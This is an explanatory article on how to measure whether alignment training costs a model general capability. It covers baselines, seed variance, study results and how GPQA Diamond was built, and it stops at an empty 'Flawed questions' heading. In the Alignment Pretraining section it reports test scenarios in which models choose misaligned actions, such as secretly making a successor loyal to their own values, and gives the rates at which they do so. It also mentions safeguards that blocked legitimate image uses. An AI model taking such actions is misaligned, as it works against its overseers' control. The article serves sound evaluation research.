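# How to judge whether alignment training preserves general capabilities: GPQA Diamond and the alignment tax

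## What the alignment tax is and how it was first measured

An alignment tax is the performance a model loses on other tasks when its developer trains it to be safer, more honest or closer to what people prefer. For example, a chatbot trained to decline dangerous requests may become a little worse at translation. Some papers on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, call this loss the safety tax. "Alignment training" covers any training with such an aim, at any stage.

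Developers who publish a new alignment method usually want to show that it does little or no harm to a model's general capabilities. They often report that the model's score on a hard science test, such as the 198-question GPQA Diamond, did not change. The strength of this evidence depends on which two models the developer compared and how small a loss the test could detect. Researchers began making such checks around 2021, and their earliest results disagreed.

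### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions. In pretraining, the developer sets these by running the model on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet, and adjusting the weights after each prediction to raise the probability of the word that came next.

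The product is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is only good at continuing text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, in French to write a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments instead of a story.

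Further training turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, often written by people for the purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scorer grades them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a simple program that checks a sum. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is a second network, the reward model, trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same result without a reward model. It uses pairs of answers and adjusts the weights to make the one a person preferred more probable relative to the one they rejected. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference training.

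These stages all change the same weights. The weights that help produce a courteous refusal also help produce French grammar and chemistry, and each update changes them to improve the current objective. If that objective doesn't include translation, nothing in the training corrects an update that harms translation. Machine-learning researchers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting. But training on one task can also improve another that uses the same skill, so we have to measure what a particular piece of training did.

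### From extra time to lost points

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about schedules, before anyone had measured it. In *aligning adds time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two hypothetical projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One builds an aligned advanced AI and takes enough care to have a better than one-in-four chance of success. The other takes every shortcut and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He argued largely by analogy with space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times as much per line as ordinary code.

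Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the notion to Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply competent, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the EA Forum's entry *alignment tax*, he saw two ways of dealing with it, getting developers to accept the tax, alone or by agreement, and doing research to reduce it.

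Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic first measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their alignment method was very light. They put a 4,600-word prompt before each task, containing fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and ran the same tests with and without it. They also tried "context distillation", which fine-tunes a model to behave as if the prompt were there.

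On two tests of Python programming, the small models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distillation each lowered scores slightly for both small and large models. Askell and colleagues also found that the layout of the Lambada questions changed the scores far more than the prompt did, which shows how easily a formatting choice can hide the effect being studied. They cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance, which matters because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights and so cannot cause forgetting.

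### Leike's three taxes

By this point the word covered delay, expense and lost ability all at once. Jan Leike, a co-lead of the OpenAI team that ran the GPT-3 experiments above, pulled them apart in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes: researchers' time, computing, pay for the people who give feedback. Leike's rough guess for OpenAI's first RLHF assistant was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
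- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike put it at three once OpenAI could reuse its code and data.

Yudkowsky's proposition was mainly about time. Everything from here on concerns the performance tax.

Suppose a model scores Z on some capability before alignment training and Z′ afterwards. There is a performance tax on that capability if Z′ is lower than Z, and the tax is negative if Z′ is higher. The tax is specific to each capability. A single training run can worsen translation, leave arithmetic unchanged and improve summarising, and an average over the three would hide these differences.

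It is hard to judge how much a four-point loss on a benchmark matters. Leike therefore suggested converting the loss into the extra computing needed when the model is used. If the aligned model needs T% more computing to raise its score from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and some procedure selects the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 to recover its old score uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100%. In Leike's other example, a model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, and he multiplies 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%. This is inconsistent with the first example, which counts only the extra answer. Counted that way, the tax would be 30%, because best-of-4 requires three extra answers on a tenth of the tasks.

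This unit is useful because a company can read it as a cost. But best-of-n helps only when the model still sometimes produces the right answer and something can recognise it. If training has erased a fact completely, more samples will not recover it, and the tax has no finite value in this unit.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found the first well-documented alignment tax from RLHF when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About forty contractors supplied the human judgements. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the fine-tuned model against that reward model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

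Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But the models trained with plain PPO scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests. SQuADv2 contains questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer. DROP contains questions that require counting or comparing figures in a paragraph. HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a description, and the remaining test was translation from French to English. In the table, "zero-shot" means the model was given only the question, and "few-shot" means it was first given some worked examples.

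| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
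| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

*Scores of the 175-billion-parameter models in Ouyang and colleagues, rounded. HellaSwag is percent correct; the other scores measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer.*

With worked examples in the prompt, plain PPO lowered scores by almost 18 points on SQuADv2, 13 on translation, 7 or 8 on DROP and 3 on HellaSwag. The largest drops were on tests that compare the model's wording with a reference. A model that has learned to answer in full, friendly sentences can score lower on these tests without losing any knowledge, so some of this tax may come from style.

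The remedy was to keep some pretraining going during the reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues called the result PPO-ptx, and its objective has three parts:

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of [ log p(t) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r is the reward model's score. The β term is a penalty that grows as the probabilities p of the model in training drift from p₀, the probabilities of the supervised model it started from. The last term rises when the model predicts t, a piece of ordinary pretraining text, well. Setting γ to zero gives plain PPO.

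An obvious alternative is to increase β, which holds the model closer to its starting point. The team tried that on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, but even a hundred times the default value did not eliminate the losses, and the reward fell sharply. The pretraining term worked better. PPO-ptx overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, matched it on few-shot SQuADv2, and recovered about three quarters of the loss on translation, without much change in the contractors' preferences.

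The recovery was incomplete, and on zero-shot DROP it was slight. GPT-3 scored 27.5, plain PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx only 15.2. Most of the drop came before any reinforcement learning, since the model scored 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning alone. The remedy also doubled the reinforcement learning time at the mixture the team chose, so part of the performance tax became a development tax. That tax was still small, because the whole PPO-ptx run used about 1.6% of the computing that had gone into pretraining GPT-3.

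### Anthropic's larger models and GPT-4

A few weeks later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported nearly the opposite. The group applied RLHF to Anthropic's models, using separate sets of human choices for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, including HellaSwag, Lambada and the multi-subject exam MMLU. Small models showed what the paper called "severe" taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base versions zero-shot, except on the quiz test TriviaQA, and equally well few-shot. Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus" and warned that work on small models alone could mislead people about large ones. They expected that the difference was partly because larger models are much less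 prone to catastrophic forgetting.

The RLHF model's zero-shot advantage over the base model disappeared in the few-shot setting, where worked examples showed the base model what sort of answer to give. This suggests that much of the advantage came from understanding the request better, and little of it from new knowledge.

Model size also cannot fully explain the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results. OpenAI's plain PPO model was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest, yet its HellaSwag score fell while Anthropic's rose, even though Anthropic mixed in no pretraining text. OpenAI trained its model to imitate human-written answers before reinforcement learning, and Anthropic did not. That imitation stage accounted for 2.8 of the 3.8 points that OpenAI's PPO model lost on zero-shot HellaSwag. This makes it a plausible explanation for the difference, but nobody ran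 the two recipes on the same model to test it.

For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI repeated the exercise by giving GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of school, university and professional exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially altered the model's capability, and the averages support this for multiple-choice exams. They do not cover the written parts, where OpenAI thought a fair comparison was difficult because its procedure favoured a model that follows instructions. The report also found that after RLHF the model's confidence in its answers was a poorer guide to how often they were right, a loss that accuracy scores do not measure.

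### Why the size of the tax matters

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax because people have an incentive to use an unaligned model if alignment makes models worse at things they care about. Leike applies this to a market in which several companies have equally good pretrained models. Customers who need a particular capability will move to a competitor whose alignment training has not reduced it. Since switching providers is easy, he thinks that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Some of those safeguards interfered with legitimate uses, and the rivals were more widely adopted, though Leike concedes that they differed in other ways too.

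The argument is weaker where nobody is competing for customers. Suppose a developer uses an aligned model to do alignment research for its next system, and that without any tax this work would cost 1% of the system's development budget. A tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to 11%, which is expensive but perhaps bearable. Leike can imagine accepting a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax for such work.

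When developers compete, a negative alignment tax would be even better than a zero one. Commercial pressure for more capable AI is strong and shows little sign of easing to allow time for safety work. A method that makes models both safer and more capable would spread without regulation or agreement, even among developers who don't care about safety. RLHF is the standard example. The leading companies all adopted it for good business reasons, because it turned text predictors into products. Bai and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their results and saw little reason to release a large model without such training.

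RLHF trains a model both to answer the question and to avoid harm, which makes this case harder to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, so their results provide little evidence about how much capability is lost by training for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained for both and found them in tension. Reward models that had learned mainly one of the two did much worse than chance at judging the other. The bonus on their tests could therefore have come from the helpfulness data and hidden a loss caused by the harmlessness data. A developer interested only in capability would keep the helpfulness data and drop the harmlessness data.

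A more basic objection is that a method that spreads because it is profitable may not make a model safe. RLHF rewards answers that look good to the people who judge them, so it reduces the faults those people can see, which are also the faults customers complain about. It gives no direct protection against faults the judges miss. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a related trap, the "dangerous valley". Better alignment can make a system safe enough for its developer to gain by releasing it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit everyone else, because other people bear part of the harm.

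Defenders of the negative tax can answer that companies would build and release powerful models anyway, and that a model without alignment training would explain how to make a weapon to anyone who asked. That seems right as a comparison with doing nothing. But it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's original claim, because a technique can raise every benchmark score while a trustworthy system still takes longer to build than an untrustworthy one.

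## Choosing the model to compare against

A claim that alignment training preserves capabilities is meaningful only if the developer names the model used for comparison. The open model Qwen-32B-instruct scored 40.4% on GPQA Diamond, and reasoning training turned it into s1.1-32B, which scored 58.6%. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then trained s1.1-32B on cautious answers to harmful requests, and its score fell to 51.5%. The final model scored 11 points higher than Qwen-32B-instruct but 7 points lower than s1.1-32B. Only the comparison with s1.1-32B measures an alignment tax, because it isolates the effect of safety training.

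Another reasoning model built on the same Qwen model scored 55.6%, up from the Qwen model's 40.4%, but fell back to 40.4% after a blunter kind of safety training. Someone who tested only the Qwen model and the final version could truthfully report an unchanged score but would miss the 15-point loss from safety training.

### Four baselines

Most of the early studies used the raw pretrained model as the baseline, which shows the combined effect of everything the developer did after pretraining. This comparison fairly tests whether an assistant is less capable than the model it came from. But it tends to make alignment training look less harmful than it is, because post-training usually also includes work on maths, coding and following instructions, and gains from that work can hide a loss from the safety stage. Papers also use the term "base model" loosely. Huang and colleagues use it for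 a model that has already learned to follow instructions, while *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, uses it for the reasoning model just before that training starts.

For that second meaning, the baseline is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from just before the alignment stage. *SAVeR²* measures the safety tax as the drop in performance on reasoning tasks from this checkpoint. According to the paper, this attributes the loss directly to the safety-alignment process. That is right if the process includes everything that happened during the stage, but some of the loss may have nothing to do with safety. Training on a thousand pieces of cookery advice would also change the weights and might lower a maths score.

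A compute-matched control deals with this by giving the baseline the same amount of further training without the alignment component. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One was trained only on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of those tasks with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution.

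This baseline can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model scores 60 before alignment training and 61 after it, while a control trained on ordinary tasks with the same amount of compute reaches 64. Alignment training didn't lower the model's score, but it left the model three points below the control, and that is the gap a developer with a fixed budget should care about.

The fourth baseline uses the same data with a different reward. With a compute-matched control, any difference could come from either the new conversations or the way the training scored them. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. That model showed no significant gain on the alignment tests, which suggests that the reward caused the original gains. The same control could show whether a capability loss came from the reward or the conversations.

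Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to change, so the equivalent control keeps the questions and replaces the example answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) did this for training sets that make models misbehave. In 104 controls with the same prompts, subject and format but different answers, the average shift in behaviour was −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the harmful sets. Fine-tuning on those subjects therefore had almost no effect by itself, and the shift depended on the answers.

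Another option is to compare against a model trained with random rewards, which keeps the prompts and the amount of training the same but removes any information about which answers are better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used this control when training open models to reason in Greek. Training with the real reward cut the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, while training with the random reward left it about the same.

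The same two researchers also made a much simpler mistake. An early draft of their paper reported that fine-tuning had raised one model's commonsense score from 63.2% to 75.8%, but the 63.2% belonged to another company's model. The fine-tuned model's own base had scored 82.4%, so the score had fallen by 6.6 points. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, gives a rule that catches most such mistakes. The rule is to run the trained model and its baseline through the same script, with the same prompts, settings and number of questions, and never to take the baseline's score from a leaderboard.

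### Other differences between the arms

Each version of the training in an experiment is called an arm. Ideally the arms differ only in the alignment component, but this is hard to arrange.

If a developer adds alignment data on top of the usual training, the aligned model gets more training steps than the baseline. If the alignment data replace some of the usual data, the step counts match, but the aligned model has seen less maths or code, which could itself cause a drop in capability. A control model trained with neutral text in place of the alignment data can show whether the drop comes from the missing material or from the alignment data themselves. A developer deciding whether to adopt the method should count the drop in either case, because the method is what displaced the material.

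The order of the training stages also matters, and a result for one order doesn't carry over to another. Huang and colleagues put safety training last, so no later training could repair the damage. A developer who puts it before reasoning training and tests only the finished model may find no loss, either because safety training caused none or because reasoning training reversed it. Testing after each of these stages distinguishes the two cases.

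Choosing the best checkpoint can show a gain where there is none. Suppose a developer saves ten equally capable checkpoints of the aligned model, and their scores vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will on average score about 3 points above the true level. If the baseline has only one checkpoint, this difference can hide a real loss of 3 points. *LODESTAR* (2026), a study of how models select answers, avoided this by judging every run at the final step of a budget fixed beforehand. For its detailed tests, it used the median of its three runs.

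The point at which training stops can determine which method looks best, even when no one deliberately chooses a checkpoint. Verma compared four ways of stabilising a training run. One led at step 40 but had no validation results after that, while another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps. Verma advises fixing the measure and the budget before starting the comparison, and preferring a score on questions kept out of training.

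### One run per arm

Two runs of the same recipe produce different models. Training starts from partly random numbers and takes the data in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Developers often train each model in a comparison only once and attribute the whole difference in scores to their method, though some of it may come from the seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for weeks before they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 Greek questions, a range of 7.7 points. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than that, and five conclusions they had already written down were no longer supported. The lowest-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so a failure to follow instructions may explain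 part of its lower score.

They give a formula for the number of runs each arm needs:

n ≈ 2 · [ (1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ ]²

σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, and Δ is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. Their σ was 4.4 points, so detecting a difference of 6.3 points required about 11 runs per arm, and detecting one of 3.2 points required about 40, but they did not have the resources for either.

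The variation may be smaller elsewhere. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained a small Gemma model with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 1.0 point on GPQA Diamond. At that level of variation, about six runs per arm would be enough to detect a loss of 2 points, and about 21 would be enough to detect a loss of 1 point. But three runs give only an imprecise estimate of σ. The 95% interval for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's estimate of 4.4 runs from 2.3 to 27.7, and the interval for an estimate of 1.0 from three runs is proportionally just as wide.

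Evidence is mixed on how much results vary between pretraining runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly between runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data in a fixed order. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a run three times with different data. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but one test of commonsense questions ranged from 63.1 to 64.8, so an average can be much steadier than the tests in it. Repeating only the last tenth also leaves out any variation that arises earlier.

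A claim of no loss based on a single run can be wrong just as easily as a claim of a gain. Verma concluded from one seed that a compressed 4-bit number format preserved a model's quality, then withdrew the claim after applying a stricter standard for repeat runs.

A single fine-tuning run is hard to justify, because repeats take little compute. The longer of Huang and colleagues' two safety trainings took about 15 minutes on eight GPUs, or 2 GPU-hours, so 40 repeats would take about 80 GPU-hours. Repeating pretraining is far more expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of its models took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000, so six runs in each of two arms would cost $420,000. One compromise is to repeat only the most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this, using three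 seeds for its central configuration and one for everything else.

### A design built from scratch: Alignment Pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested whether the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects its behavior. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of better material, a stage called midtraining. One model also received synthetic documents, about 1% of its tokens, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. Another received similar documents in which the AI systems behave badly. A third had most discussion of AI filtered out of its training text, and the baseline received only the ordinary text. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

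To measure alignment, the team gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own values. Before post-training, the baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. Those questions used the same scenarios as the synthetic documents. On 1,503 questions for which the team had generated no documents, the rates were 40% for the baseline and 6% for the other model.

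The capability tests were run after post-training. PIQA tests whether a model can pick the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday task, IFEval tests whether it follows instructions, and CUTE tests how well it handles letters and spelling.

| Test | Baseline | Aligned documents throughout | Aligned, midtraining only | Aligned, final 1bn tokens only | Misaligned documents throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
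| MMLU (exam questions) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 | 51 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 | 80 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 | 37 |
| PIQA | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| IFEval | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 | 65 |
| PopQA (facts) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| CUTE | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 | 26 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 | 46 |

*Scores in percent for the post-trained models of Tice and colleagues.*

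Tice and colleagues report an average loss of 2 to 4 points and call it a "minimal safety tax". That seems too generous for the model trained with aligned documents throughout, whose seven published scores fell by about 4.6 points on average. Most of that loss comes from drops of 11 points each on ARC Easy and PIQA. On ARC Easy, the share of wrong answers rose from 15% to 26%. On PIQA, where guessing would score 50%, the model's margin over chance was only about a third of the baseline's.

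The arm with misaligned documents received the same amount of synthetic text, and its average fell by about 3.3 points, so most of the loss probably has little to do with the documents being about *well-behaved* AI. The loss could come from adding synthetic text at all, from luck, or from the order of the data, which the team reshuffled in both of these arms but not in the baseline. The cause matters for anyone hoping to reduce the loss, but the 4.6 points are still the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to use the method as it stands.

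Adding the aligned documents late looks better, lowering scores by about 2 points on average. But that average includes a six-point drop on MMLU, which the paper describes as largely consistent. The aligned content alone doesn't explain the drop, because adding aligned documents late to the filtered model left MMLU at 52, close to the 53 and 52 measured when misaligned documents were added at the same stages. Either the effect depends on the earlier training data or it is a fluke of running each arm only once. The experiment can't distinguish these, and the team acknowledges that it could not afford repeat seeds.

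I would call the tax of the late version small but uncertain, and that of the full version moderate. Both are "far from catastrophic", as the paper puts it. The benefit should also be measured after post-training, as the capability losses were, whereas the fall from 45% to 9% is for models before it. After post-training, with a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with aligned documents throughout did so 9% of the time. The matched control, trained on documents about *misbehaving* AI, did so 21% of the time. The aligned content therefore accounts for 12 points of the 25-point improvement over the baseline, or about half.

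OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a follow-up on a model similar to o4-mini. Between pretraining and reasoning training, one version received aligned documents, one received misaligned documents, and a baseline skipped the step. After identical reasoning training, the three did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond or a test of competitive programming. This is encouraging for the finished model, but the documents could have done damage that the reasoning training then repaired. On OpenAI's chat tests of alignment, the versions trained on either kind of document matched or beat the baseline. In contrast, when Tice and colleagues added misaligned documents only at midtraining, their post-trained model chose the misaligned action more often than their baseline did, 42% of the time against 34% with the same prompt as above.

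Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, controlled the data more tightly. They inserted short moral reflections into about 10% of a 3-billion-parameter model's pretraining documents and kept the documents in the same order as in the baseline. In an arm meant to learn nothing from harmful text, they left that text in place but switched off learning on it, so that the batches still matched exactly. To test timing, they trained two arms on the same text, but spread the reflections throughout in one and held them back until midtraining in the other. The reflections still added 0.55% to the baseline's token count, but this design makes data order or missing material a much less likely explanation for a difference.

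### Picking a baseline

A developer with full access to the training can proceed as follows:

1. Decide what the claim is about. For the cost of a stage as it stands, use the checkpoint just before that stage. For the cost of the alignment component, use a compute-matched control.
2. Start both arms from the same checkpoint, keep the shared data in the same order, and put both through the same later stages.
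3. If the result could be due to the new material itself, add an arm with the same prompts and an ordinary reward or ordinary answers.
4. Fix the step at which every arm will be tested before training begins.
5. Train the baseline several times first. The spread of its scores gives a rough σ, and the formula above then gives the number of runs each arm needs.
6. Test every arm with one script. Include the pretrained model for context, but don't base the claim on it.

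An outsider has to work with whatever the developer released:

1. List the released versions of the model and find out what training separates them. Check that the supposed baseline has the same size, generation and maker.
2. If the checkpoint just before alignment training is available, compare with that. The result applies to the whole stage, including any other training mixed into it.
3. If only the pretrained and finished models are available, report the difference as the effect of all post-training. A rise does not rule out an alignment tax.
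4. To test a method rather than a product, apply it to an open model, as Huang and colleagues did, and train a control on an equal amount of neutral material. Both are cheap enough to repeat. Minder and colleagues have also released their models and pretraining checkpoints, which allow a comparison from scratch without paying for the pretraining.
5. Treat a difference of a few points between two released models as undecided unless the developer reports how much repeat runs vary. Testing the same two models again will not reveal it.

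## What GPQA Diamond measures and where it still discriminates

A developer with a baseline also needs a test that would reveal a loss of capability. The usual choice is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which blind guessing scores about 25%. David Rein and colleagues selected the questions from a larger set they built in 2023, GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A").

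### How the questions were written and checked

Rein's team paid specialists an average of almost $100 an hour to write hard questions in their own fields. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer each question and commented on it. The writer could then revise it once before a third specialist tried to answer it. Three skilled people from other fields also attempted each question. They could search the web freely, earned large bonuses for right answers, and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. The whole set cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

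The specialists who checked the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Rein's team read their comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. People from outside the field chose the writer's answer 34% of the time, even with web access.

A question entered the Diamond set if both specialists who checked it answered correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, also lists the condition that no more than one of the three outsiders answered correctly.

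The 65% and the 74% both describe the full, unfiltered set. People often cite the 65% for Diamond, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another public leaderboard, cites both the 65% and the 34%. The 34% cannot be right for Diamond, because the selection rule limits non-specialists to at most one correct answer in three. The specialists' true score on Diamond must be well above 65%, but it would be a poor human benchmark anyway, because the team selected the questions partly based on those same specialists' answers.

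### Why a science quiz became the check for lost ability

GPQA Diamond was one of the first two tests in the public database of test results that the research group Epoch AI opened. It appeals to people checking an alignment method partly because it is convenient to run. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a ready-made version of the test, lists full runs from December 2025 that took 2 minutes for GPT-5.1, 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70 for Gemini 3 Pro. At the prices and answer lengths Vals AI lists, one pass through the 198 questions costs about $19 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 with the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B. A short program grades the answers by looking for a phrase such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, so grading needs no human or AI judge.

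Outsiders can also reproduce published scores. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the published ones. No difference was larger than chance would explain. For example, OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%.

That agreement depends on using similar settings. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in the Inspect Evals run and 86.6% at Vals AI, probably because it reasoned for longer at Vals AI. The Inspect Evals run finished all the questions in about two minutes, while a single question at Vals AI took 86 seconds on average.

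GPQA Diamond's subject matter also makes its scores easier to interpret, because alignment data consist mostly of conversations about harmful requests, honesty and tone, and contain little quantum mechanics or organic chemistry. Alignment training therefore has no obvious direct way to raise the score, and a fall is probably a side effect. A test of instruction-following would be harder to interpret because many alignment methods train that skill deliberately.

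An unchanged score still supports only a narrow claim. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on an Epoch AI podcast that a model with a high score can be expected to answer other self-contained, graduate-level science questions. The test cannot show how much the model would help a working scientist. His colleague Tom Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than had appeared by the time models reached 50%.

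### Specialist knowledge or reasoning?

Developers often present GPQA as a test of reasoning. Critics reply that specialist training separates those who pass from those who fail, because the team that built it wanted questions that clever people from other fields could not answer even with the web. Adamczewski takes a position in between, saying that a model has to combine a good deal of knowledge and then do "a bit of reasoning" about it.

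In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate knowledge from reasoning on a collection of science tests that includes GPQA. They extracted individual facts from a strong reasoning model's chain of thought for a question and put them into another model's prompt. Ordinary models given these facts outscored their reasoning-trained versions without them by 10% or more. Li and colleagues concluded that recalling the right knowledge is a critical bottleneck.

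The result doesn't quite separate knowledge from reasoning, because a list of the relevant facts also shows the model which facts are relevant, and working that out is part of solving the problem. In other results from the same paper, facts taken from a reasoning model's notes helped its base model even when the base model already knew them, so one effect of reasoning training is to help a model recall what it knows.

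Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built 144 pairs of short problems that need the same steps but different knowledge for *IsoSci*. One pair asks for the pressure of a gas and the acidity of a solution, and both problems require recalling a formula, inserting the numbers and calculating. The researchers then compared five reasoning models, or models in reasoning mode, with ordinary counterparts. In 69 cases reasoning fixed at least one problem of a pair, and in 63 of those it fixed only one. They read this as showing that 91% of the gains depended on knowledge, since better reasoning should have helped with both.

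This evidence is weaker than it looks, because random changes would also have produced a figure above 90%. Reasoning fixed only about 5% of the individual problems. If those fixes had fallen at random, two or three pairs would have improved on both sides, compared with the six that did. The comparison between o3-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o-mini is more useful for choosing a test. o3-mini scored 19.2 points higher on GPQA Diamond but 24.7 points lower on the new problems, so GPQA Diamond does not simply measure skill at short scientific calculations.

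Reasoning clearly contributes to GPQA Diamond scores. Vals AI tested several models with their thinking mode on and off, which leaves the stored knowledge the same. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% with thinking on and 79.6% with it off, and Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super scored 62.4% and 47.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with thinking off, but it wrote equally long answers in both modes.

The dispute affects how to interpret a drop in score. If the test mainly measures knowledge, a model that drops seven points after safety training has become worse at recalling specialist facts, and it should also do worse on simple factual questions. If the test mainly measures reasoning, the model has become worse at working through problems, and its mathematics should suffer too. GPQA Diamond alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The method of Li and colleagues could help, by giving the baseline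 and aligned models the same list of facts for each question. If the gap between their scores closes, the loss was probably one of recall.

### Flawed questions

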